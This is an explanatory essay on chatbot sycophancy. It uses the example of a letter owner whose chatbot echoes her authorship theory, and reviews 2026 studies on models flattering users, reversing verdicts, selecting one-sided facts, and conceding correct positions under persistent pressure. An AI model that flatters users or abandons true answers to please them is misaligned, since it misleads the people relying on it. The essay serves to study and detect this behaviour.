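The more serious problem is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the chatbot repeats the owner's opinion about half of the letters and judges the other half independently. It is still 80 percent accurate, because her opinions are as accurate as its own, but it agrees with her much more often.

| Pair | Agreement if the chatbot is independent | Agreement if it echoes the owner half the time |
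|---|---|---|
| Owner and chatbot | 68% | 84% |
| Owner and archivist | 62% | 62% |
| Chatbot and archivist | 62% | 62% |

The average product for the owner and the chatbot rises from 0.36 to 0.68, and the others stay at 0.24. The method then gives

a₁² = 0.68 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.68

a₃² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.68 = 0.085

The method rates the owner and the chatbot at about 91 percent and the archivist at about 65 percent, although nobody's accuracy has changed. It assumes that two people agree only because both are tracking the truth, so it counts the extra agreement as skill. Because it rates the owner and the chatbot so highly, it attributes most of their many disagreements with the archivist to his mistakes.

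These errors reinforce each other when the three disagree. Suppose the owner and the chatbot say that the politician wrote a letter, and the archivist says that he didn't. Someone who believed the estimated accuracies would be 98 percent sure that the archivist was wrong, but should be only 72 percent sure given the true accuracies and the echo.

You can't detect the mistake from the three agreement rates, because three unknowns can fit three equations exactly. A fourth judge makes a check possible. You can divide four judges into two pairs in three ways, and if all four are independent, multiplying the two pairs' average products should give the same result each time. Suppose a second archivist joins, also independent and 70 percent accurate. Pairing the owner with the chatbot and the archivists with each other gives 0.68 × 0.16, or about 0.11, whereas the other two divisions each give 0.24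 × 0.24, or about 0.06.

This mismatch shows that some of the judges' errors are linked, but not which judges'. The agreement rates would be the same if the owner and the chatbot really were 91 percent accurate, the archivists were 65 percent accurate, and the archivists sometimes copied each other. A fifth judge could help us tell which explanation is right, but only if we already knew that this judge was independent of the others.

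### How people judge an AI in experiments

Two experimental datasets analysed in 2026 are relevant to how people treat an AI whose reliability is uncertain. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. About half were told how accurate the AI was and how its developers had trained it, and the rest were told neither.

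Agreement from the AI had less effect than one might expect from the models of runaway trust. When participants were more than about 62 percent confident that someone was over 21, hearing the AI agree made no measurable difference to their confidence on average. Their confidence changed most when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly. This was true whether or not they had information about the AI's accuracy.

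Neither Bayes' rule with a fixed accuracy nor belief-based trust predicts this pattern. Under Bayes' rule, an adviser that is 80 percent accurate should move someone from 0.50 to 0.80 but only from 0.05 to 0.17. Someone who judged the AI by her own beliefs would also trust it less after a surprising answer. Perhaps participants realised they had little basis for their more extreme guesses about a stranger's age. The owner of the letter is much more invested in her theory, and her chatbot gives reasons, so she might respond very differently.

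*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people in the other experiment, who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, they learned whether it was correct and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases, their estimate didn't change.

The right change was often small, so an unchanged estimate doesn't necessarily show a refusal to learn. The researchers' Bayesian benchmark treats a person's initial opinion as equivalent to some number of earlier observations, often ten. With ten, someone who began with an expected accuracy of 70 percent should move to 8/11, or about 73 percent, after one correct answer, and to 7/11, or about 64 percent, after one mistake. Many people might not bother to report a change of three points. Overall, participants' estimates moved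 about half as much as the benchmark implied. The estimates that did change moved by about the right amount, though this comparison leaves out those that should have changed and didn't. Biswas and colleagues note that an unchanged estimate could reflect rounding or fatigue as well as an unchanged belief.

So people may adjust their trust slowly even when every answer is checked. Someone who checks only a few answers would benefit from keeping a written tally.

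### How small a check is enough?

A check avoids the circularity if its result doesn't depend on the owner's opinion or on anything the chatbot has told her. For example, she could collect some unsigned letters whose authors are known from signed drafts, and ask the chatbot who wrote them without revealing the answers or her own guesses. Confident or scholarly prose doesn't count as a check. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested an AI memory system that inferred reliability from wording, and the system gave a confidently phrased falsehood a score of 0.96.

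How many answers she needs to check depends on what she wants to know. Very few are enough to distinguish a source that is right 80 percent of the time from one that is wrong 80 percent of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the better source by four, so three in a row multiply them by 64. That would be enough to tell which of the two mirror-image solutions to the three-source problem is correct. But if her true accuracy is 80 percent, she would need to check about 60 of her own answers to have roughly an 80 percent chance of showing that the 91 percent rating is inflated.

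She doesn't have to check the chatbot itself. Suppose that later discoveries have tested enough of the archivist's past attributions to establish that he is right 70 percent of the time, so that a₃ is 0.4. His average product with the owner is 0.24, so

a₁ = 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6

This gives her true accuracy of 80 percent, and the same calculation gives the chatbot's. Neither uses the agreement between the owner and the chatbot, so the echo can't distort them. Two independent judges with these accuracies would have an average product of 0.36, but the owner and the chatbot have one of 0.68. If copying explains the difference, the share of letters on which the chatbot echoes her is

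(0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.5

One outsider with a known record is therefore enough to measure the accuracy of the other two and the size of the echo, if the outsider's errors are independent of theirs.

The record also has to come from similar questions. A chatbot that correctly identifies who wrote famous letters may have very little information about an obscure politician. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's analysis of training suggests that it may also be more likely to defer to her on questions where it has no settled answer. Letters by other minor figures of the 1790s would make a better test, especially if nobody has published who wrote them anywhere the chatbot could have had access to.

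## Would the adviser have said the same to someone who believed the opposite?

If the owner can't find similar letters with known authors, she can still use a counterfactual test to check whether the chatbot's replies depend on her opinion. She asks about the letter in two new conversations, saying in one that she thinks the politician wrote it and in the other that she thinks he didn't. Then she compares the replies.

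The test needs no ground truth because the letter is the same in both conversations. The identity of its author therefore can't explain why the chatbot calls the spelling distinctive in one and commonplace in the other. If the replies differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what she said. The test can even detect a matched echo, which doesn't show in her credences.

Asking from both sides is important because it helps distinguish flattery from a stable preference. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a small model, Llama 3 8B, agreed 90 percent of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books. But on seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with whichever side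 the user took, 93 percent of the time on average.

### If her opinion is evidence

The main objection to the test is that different replies may be reasonable, because her hunch is also evidence and deserves some weight, though it is hard to say how much. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested whether models would agree with false medical claims from different kinds of user. In longer exchanges, the odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a medical student and 1.23 times as high for a nurse. Some deference to a physician makes sense, but it is harder to see why a medical student's word should count for so much more than a nurse's.

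Atwell and colleagues deal with the objection by comparing the user's opinion with somebody else's. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome in three ways:

- with a piece of evidence and no opinion
- with the evidence and the opinion of a third party, who has a common first name and believes the outcome will happen
- with the evidence and the same opinion stated by the user, as "I believe"

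If the model treats an opinion purely as evidence, its answer should shift about as far when the opinion comes from a stranger as when it comes from the user. By this measure, any extra shift toward the user's opinion counts as sycophancy.

They measure movement in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the chatbot gives these probabilities that the politician wrote the letter:

| Version | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
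|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| "Emma believes he wrote it" | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| "I believe he wrote it" | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.10 |

The total shift is 0.69. Emma's opinion accounts for 0.21 of it, and the remaining 0.48 is the extra shift for the user. Each shift is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the chatbot treated Emma's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.24 and multiplied the odds by a further 1.62 because the opinion was the user's.

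Atwell and colleagues used three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour would be socially acceptable. The table shows the average shifts when they asked each question once, and the extra shift for the user when they asked it five times with some randomness in the replies.

| Model | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | Extra shift for the user, asked five times |
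|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.205 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.115 |

If these are natural logarithms, the extra shift multiplies the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. All six models are small or old by current standards. The figures also depend on how the researchers asked, since the largest figure fell by more than two thirds when they asked five times.

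GPT-4o mini moved further in total than Phi-4, 0.398 against 0.294, but about four fifths of its movement also occurred when the opinion was a third party's. A test without the third party would have rated GPT-4o mini as more sycophantic than Phi-4.

But the comparison is imperfect, because the owner may know more than Emma, which would justify some extra movement. As Atwell and colleagues point out, mentioning only a supporter may also hint at what the user thinks, so the shift for the third party could include some sycophancy. The wording differs slightly too. The version without an opinion tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, while the others present it as somebody's reason for a belief. That may be why the two Llama models moved slightly away from the third party's view.

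A model can also get a low score by deferring to everyone. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to give answers consistent with its own probabilities. Its extra shift for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but its shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.657. Its total shift for the user, which is the sum of the two, therefore fell by only about a third.

### What consistency can't show

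Their second measure is whether the user's opinion makes the model less consistent with its own probabilities. Suppose the chatbot says that its starting credence that the politician wrote the letter is 0.5, and that the spelling would match with probability 0.6 if he did and 0.4 if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, its credence after a match should be 0.6. If it says 0.70 after the match, and 0.75 once the owner gives her opinion, its error grows from 0.10 to 0.15. But if it underreacts to the match and says 0.52, then 0.57 after her opinion, its error shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03.

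In the experiments, when models had already overreacted to the evidence and the user's opinion pushed them further, their typical error rose by between 0.03 and 0.21. When they had underreacted, the push reduced their error by between 0.09 and 0.36. The increase is true by definition, because a push away from the benchmark always adds error, but the decrease isn't, because a strong push could overshoot. Atwell and colleagues don't regard the decrease as an improvement in reasoning, because the model gets closer to the right number for the wrong reason.

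This measure doesn't show whether the politician wrote the letter. If the chatbot wrongly believes that a spelling was rare in the 1790s, it can reason consistently from that mistake to a confident wrong answer and still have an error of zero. The method is based on the idea that opinions are evidence, but its benchmark leaves out the user's opinion, so a justified shift toward a well-informed user counts as an error.

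### Reversed verdicts

A reversed verdict is easier to recognise than a shift in probability. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 percent of the time. Then they started new conversations in which the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdicts least often, 5 percent of the time, and Mistral 7B most often, 56 percent of the time.

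More capable models reversed less often. By contrast, the earlier *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's larger PaLM models followed users' opinions more than smaller ones did on questions without correct answers.

Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise a reversed verdict from the reply alone. This would be useful to the owner because she could check the forty replies she already has without running new conversations. On average, the best detector had a 70 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen reversed reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen steady one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the detectors did little better than guessing.

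The detectors also worked less well on unfamiliar models. In one comparison, they averaged 67 percent on models from the family they were trained on and 60 percent on other families. A detector trained on several families together scored 79 percent on GPT models it had never seen. The best detector trained on GPT replies scored 65 percent, so the two set-ups probably aren't comparable.

The owner can't learn much about a single conversation from a detector with scores like these. If a chatbot reverses its verdict only 5 percent of the time, most of the replies the detector flags will be false alarms. She would learn more by asking the question again and stating the opposite opinion.

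### Holding out for 25 rounds

A chatbot might pass the test on its first reply and still give in later. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 rounds and adapted each message to the previous reply. Half of the conversations began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half began with a question based on a stereotype. The table shows how often four commercial models had endorsed the falsehood or stereotype by the fifth and the twenty-fifth round.

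| Model | False assumption, round 5 | False assumption, round 25 | Stereotype, round 5 | Stereotype, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

(The figures for false assumptions include 2 to 8 percent of cases in which the model never gave the correct answer in the first place.)

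The models seem to have given in without being convinced by the arguments. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for appeals to logic. Among models whose written reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses, even though the reply conceded the point.

This test requires a judge who knows the correct answer. Researchers could adapt it for open questions by having two equally persistent simulated users argue opposite sides. If the chatbot ended up agreeing with both, researchers would know that at least one of its concessions was wrong, without having to know which. The owner's situation also differs from the test in that her chatbot agreed with her from the start, so she had no resistance to wear down.

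### Asking instead of telling

The simplest remedy is for her to ask the chatbot without telling it what she thinks. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements. They gave every version to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced that" produced more sycophancy than "I believe that", which produced more than a bare statement. Rewriting a statement as a question before the model answered it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

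These scores may exaggerate the benefit. The graders looked for things like excessive agreement and flattery, and a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. So a low score doesn't show that the substance of the answer improved.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, provide more direct evidence because they reversed the user's opinion and compared the answers. Their score is

S = log₁₀ (share of yes answers when the user leans yes ÷ share of yes answers when the user leans no)

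with a tiny constant added to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If the chatbot says that the politician wrote the letter 80 percent of the time when the owner leans that way and 40 percent when she leans the other way, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. In one task, Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers. Its score was 1.83 when users told it to consider that the first answer was certainly better, or certainly not, which means that it chose that answer almost 70 times as often in the first case. When users put the same opinion as a leading question ("Isn't it certainly A?"), its score was close to zero.

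A negative score is also a problem, because a contrarian reply still depends on the user's opinion and is no better as evidence than a flattering one. On contested debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35 when users sounded certain, so it said yes to users who were sure of yes less than half as often as it did to users who were sure of no.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic had mixed results. It made Llama agree more with users and made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 disagree too readily. A longer prompt, which took the model through what it would say if the user had assumed the opposite, brought most scores close to zero.

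But even if a chatbot gives both sides the same answer, it might have answered differently if nobody had expressed an opinion. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to decide cases such as loan applications as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender. This removed some of its average bias, but its individual answers moved further from those it gave when the information really was missing, with the average gap rising from 3.85 to 9.24 in log odds. Putting the question to a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the information worked, and also greatly reduced sycophancy toward users' opinions. So the owner should open a new chat instead of telling the current one to forget her theory.

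### True facts that only one side hears

Comparing verdicts can miss a chatbot that selects facts to fit the user's belief. Suppose the letter has eight unusual spellings, four that match the politician's and four that don't. When the owner says the politician wrote it, the chatbot mentions three matches and one mismatch. When she says he didn't, it mentions one match and three mismatches. Everything in both replies is true, and both might end with the same cautious verdict.

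To catch this, she has to compare which facts appear in each reply. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by counting considerations. They also had a model rate each chatbot's flattery from 1 to 9. By both measures, chatbots were sycophantic on average across the 30 tasks.

Here the test also partly fixes the problem, because the two replies together contain more of the evidence than either does alone. In the example, she would learn of between three and four matches and the same number of mismatches, depending on how much the replies overlap. She still wouldn't learn about any spelling the chatbot left out both times.

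### Advice that ought to differ

Sometimes the reply should depend on the user. Good advice for the daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home may depend on whether she cares most about his independence or his safety. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the reply gets worse by some standard as a result. A counterfactual test can establish the first two, but someone has to judge whether the reply got worse.

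The rate of reversed verdicts is hard to interpret because a person's preference can be relevant to whether a choice is good for them. Jiang and colleagues treat every reversal as sycophancy, reasoning that the user gives no new information. The models reversed their verdicts 39 percent of the time on education and 32 percent on relationships, but only 7 percent on the environment, where one person's preference matters less. Some of the reversals on personal topics may have been sensible.

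A practical solution is to separate the facts from the advice. The daughter's values can properly affect what the chatbot recommends, but they shouldn't affect its estimate of how likely her father is to fall at home.

A reply can also sound less flattering while taking the user's side more firmly. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested romantic advice by telling the same story from each partner's perspective. Follow-up questions made some replies less validating, but they could also make the advice depend more on which partner told the story and bring the model closer to the user's moral stance.

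### Conversations that can't be rerun

The owner would most like to test the forty-message conversation that convinced her, but she can't rerun it with one belief changed, because each message responded to the one before it. If she had begun by doubting the politician, she would have asked different questions and brought up different evidence, and the conversation could have gone many ways.

She could change her opinion in the last message only and ask for a new reply. This shows whether the chatbot responds to her latest statement, but the earlier messages still reveal what she thinks. Or she could start a new conversation with a neutral summary of the evidence. That removes her opinion, but she and the chatbot may have looked for only one kind of evidence in the first conversation.

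A test of single replies can also make a spiral look less dangerous than it is. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question once, the smallest extra shift they found was 0.069, which multiplies the odds by 1.07. If the owner's odds rose by that factor after each of forty replies, her credence would go from 0.50 to 0.94.

### A test she can run in new chats

The owner should test her own question instead of relying on a chatbot's general reputation. In *Why LLMs Give In*, sycophancy varied far more from one medical question to another than from one model to another. She could proceed as follows:

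1. Turn off the chatbot's memory and open a new chat. Describe the letter and the evidence on both sides, and name several possible authors. Ask for the probability that each one wrote it and the best evidence for and against each. Don't say whom you suspect.
2. Paste the same text into three more new chats, adding one sentence to each: "I think the politician wrote it", "I don't think the politician wrote it" and "My brother thinks the politician wrote it".
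3. Repeat all four versions five times, always in a new chat.
4. Compare the politician's probability across the versions, and list which facts appear in which replies.
5. In one more chat, add an invented fact that ought to matter, such as a record that puts the politician abroad when someone posted the letter. The probability should change.

Repetition matters because chatbots' answers vary anyway. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, found that merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers from six older models. If the chatbot's probabilities typically vary by five points from chat to chat, five chats of each kind would probably reveal a difference of about ten points. Yes-or-no answers are much less informative, so she would need about 90 chats of each kind to detect that the chatbot names the politician 70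 percent of the time when she favours him and 50 percent when she doesn't.

Without the last step, a chatbot that ignores everything users say would pass. Bhalla and Gligorić ran a similar check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that it still responded to real evidence after their longer prompt had made it resistant to opinions.

If the replies do differ, the third-party version helps her interpret the result. A chatbot that shifts its answer as far toward her brother's opinion as toward hers may be treating both as evidence, though perhaps giving them too much weight. In either case, the replies to the version without an opinion are the ones to use.

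A pass would show only that the chatbot's first reply doesn't depend much on her stated opinion. The chatbot could still give in during a longer conversation, and it might guess whom she suspects if most of the evidence she pastes in is about one man. A pass also wouldn't mean the answer is right. If the chatbot learned about the politician from a single mistaken biography, it would repeat the mistake to users whatever they believed.

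## What happens to people's confidence in experiments?

A chatbot that fails the counterfactual test does little harm to a user who gives its replies the right weight. Researchers have studied how much weight people give these replies by pairing them with different kinds of chatbot and measuring the people's confidence afterwards.

### A guessing game with five chatbots

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested its theory on 557 people with a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players try to work out the hidden rule that the numbers 2-4-6 follow. They tend to guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". In this version, the rule was just that all three numbers are even.

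The game had three rounds. In each one, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then supplied the other two sequences, and the researchers set up five versions of it:

- a confirming chatbot, which chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12
- a disconfirming chatbot, which chose sequences that broke the guess but followed the true rule, such as 2-8-14
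- a random chatbot, which used a ready-made list of random even numbers and ignored the guess
- a default chatbot, with no instructions about how to choose sequences
- an agreeable chatbot, with instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically but none about how to choose sequences

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
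| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the agreeable chatbot, 11.8 percent of people found the rule, so there is no sign that adding flattery to the default made people do worse. Ratings can't go below 0, so the random group's fall of 56.8 points means they rated their first guess at least 56.8 on average, after seeing a single sequence.

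Random examples had such a large effect because they almost always refute the guess "even numbers going up by two". There are 125,000 ways to choose three even numbers in order from 2 to 100, allowing repeats, and only 48 of them go up by twos. A random example that did fit would be about 2,600 times as probable under that guess as under the true rule. But when the confirming chatbot offers 8-10-12, the likelihood ratio is 1, because it would have picked a sequence like that under either rule.

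### How strong is the evidence?

In the random group, 16.1 percent of people dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group, perhaps because the random sequences frustrated them. These dropouts can't explain the fall in confidence. Even if all the missing people had gone from 0 to 100, the random group's average would still have dropped by about 32 points. Even if 16 percent of the group had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would still have been about 25 percent.

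Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant, and the difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots was significant only on a one-sided test. The paper also reports that the default and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent discovery rates, but it counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, so a chatbot that tripled the default's discovery rate could count as equivalent to it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that confirming examples raise confidence and that independent examples help people find the rule, but much less evidence that confirming examples are worse for discovery than disconfirming ones.

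The task was also artificial. A typical participant finished it in 5.4 minutes, and participants had no long-held beliefs about the rule. They could rely on every sequence to follow the rule, but the letter's owner can't get a set of examples that the politician is known to have written in the same frame of mind.

### Confidence that never meets a surprise

If the researchers hadn't known the rule either, they couldn't have counted discoveries, but they would still have had each participant's guesses and ratings and the sequences in between. A possible sign of reinforcement would be someone keeping the same guess, seeing only sequences that fitted it and becoming more confident. *A Rational Analysis* doesn't report a test of this sign for individual participants, although the study collected the kind of records needed for one.

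Participants can also be right to keep their guess and become more confident in it. If the rule really had been "even numbers going up by two", every sequence in a random list of valid examples would have fitted their guess. Because the list didn't depend on what they guessed, it could have included sequences that didn't fit if they had been wrong. The confirming chatbot would have shown them only sequences that fitted, whether or not their guess was right.

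Surprising people doesn't guarantee that they will find the answer, either. The disconfirming chatbot was designed to surprise people, but only about half as many found the rule with it as with the random chatbot. This may be because its sequences refuted the current guess but left similar ones intact. After seeing 2-8-14, for example, a player could switch to "even numbers with equal gaps". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out many more guesses. Still, a player who becomes less sure of a wrong guess has learned something, even if she never finds the right one.

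A chatbot can also produce surprises that carry no information, as the matched echo does when it contradicts the user 40 percent of the time. So the owner of the letter should consider both whether the chatbot surprised her and where the surprise came from. Before asking her next question, she could write down a finding that would make her doubt the politician, such as a record showing he was abroad. If no such finding appears in forty messages, she should ask whether the chatbot would have mentioned one if it existed.

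### When both sides become more certain

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One group talked to the ordinary chatbot, one to a version that validated their views, and one to a version that challenged them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

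Across the experiments, validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones made them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, so the political experiments show what a chatbot can do when instructed to be sycophantic. In the number game, however, the default chatbot had much the same effect on confidence as the one instructed to confirm.

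The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots supported or challenged participants with facts, and others did so without facts. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed talking to them mainly because of the validation. The simulated factual sycophant also misleads users through one-sided facts.

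A person who hears several new facts in favour of gun control has some reason to become more confident. But the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If supporters and opponents both become more certain after talking to the same chatbot, at least one side must be moving away from the right answer, if there is one. An observer can see this without knowing which side it is.

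The challenging chatbots made people less extreme, but that doesn't necessarily mean people learned. The chatbots were supposed to challenge everyone, so an observer could have predicted that supporters and opponents would both move toward the middle. This predictable movement is also drift, but in the opposite direction from entrenchment.

### Who was in the right?

Personal conflicts are closer to the letter, because there is often no agreed way to settle them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

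Participants rated how right they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who received affirming replies gave ratings that were 62 and 43 percent higher in the imagined disputes and 25 percent higher in the real ones (an average of about 5.2 instead of 4.2). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined disputes and 10 percent in the real ones.

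These figures compare approval with disapproval, so some of the difference could come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore don't show how much an approving chatbot raises a user's confidence compared with talking to nobody.

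In the real conflicts, we can't tell from the difference in ratings alone which group better understood what happened. But the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and an observer can check for that omission without deciding who was right. The letter's owner could similarly check whether the chatbot ever discussed another possible author in any detail.

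### Users notice agreement but still call it objective

People often misjudge how biased sycophantic advisers are. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the ones that challenged them highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University (2026). *A Rational Analysis* overstates this result by citing it as evidence that people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

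We would expect the contrast seen in the political experiments if people judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Misjudging a source this way matters because, in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

General distrust of AI didn't provide much protection. In the same experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how much the affirming replies influenced their judgement. So the letter's owner can't assume that her doubts about chatbots will protect her.

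People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95 percent of the time. The difference was large for uncritical agreement and much smaller for excitement. Asking the owner how often the chatbot disagreed with her would therefore be more useful than asking whether it seemed objective.

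A user may also have little to compare a chatbot's agreement with. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, and each model, on average, gave more considerations for the user's side than against it. If all the chatbots she has used lean toward her, a typical amount of agreement might seem neutral.

It is less clear whether users want even more agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than disapproving ones. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic, people found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people dislike disapproval but get tired of excessive praise. Neither result shows that a user's satisfaction is a good indicator of whether she has learned anything.

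### How a small bias can grow

These experiments mostly involved a single short conversation. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found, in experiments with 1,401 participants, that AI systems tended to amplify biases and that interacting with these systems made people more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other, which Glickman and Sharot attribute both to the AI's amplification and to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

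A simple model shows why amplification matters. Suppose a user's estimate is biased by an amount b, and the chatbot's estimate is biased in the same direction by k times as much. If the user moves a fraction w of the way toward the chatbot, her new bias is

b × [1 + w(k − 1)]

If k is 2 and w is 0.2, her bias grows by 20 percent with each exchange and doubles after about four. If k is 1, the chatbot repeats her estimate exactly and her bias doesn't change.

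In this model, an exact echo is harmless because the user only averages the two estimates and doesn't count agreement as new evidence. To check for amplification, the owner of the letter could write down her own probability before asking for the chatbot's. If the chatbot is always a little more confident than she is, even when she changes her mind, it is probably exaggerating her opinion. If it always matches her but she keeps becoming more confident, she is probably counting its agreement as new evidence.

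### Confidence in what?

A rise in confidence can also be healthy. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had made the best decision, both on tasks with a correct answer, where they had also become more accurate, and on tasks without one.

After the chats, people could be more confident in their final decision without being more confident in the side they had first favoured. The researchers separately asked how sure people were that the best choice lay above a certain threshold, such as giving away more than half of their money. The chats didn't measurably widen the gap in these answers between people who had initially leaned in opposite directions.

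Many studies measure only how confident people are, which combines confidence in their original opinion with confidence in a new one. If the letter's owner ends up more confident, she may be surer that the politician wrote the letter, or surer of a different theory that she reached during the conversation. Only the first would suggest that the chatbot had reinforced her original opinion.

### Is changing your mind a sign of learning?

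If reinforcement keeps people at their original opinion, moving away from it might seem to show that they have learned something. In the best-known example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described their theory and the evidence that convinced them, and the chatbot argued against that evidence. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later.

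If we treat the ratings as credences, someone who started 80 percent sure would end up 64 percent sure. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.44 would produce the same shift, which is modest for a conversation devoted to refuting her reasons.

The chatbot was arguing against the user's opinion, so an echo can't explain this result. But someone can persuade you without giving you good reason to believe them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 people rate moral scenarios and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. The chatbot made people stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, while a control chatbot produced no change. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated it as no more or less likable or convincing than the control.

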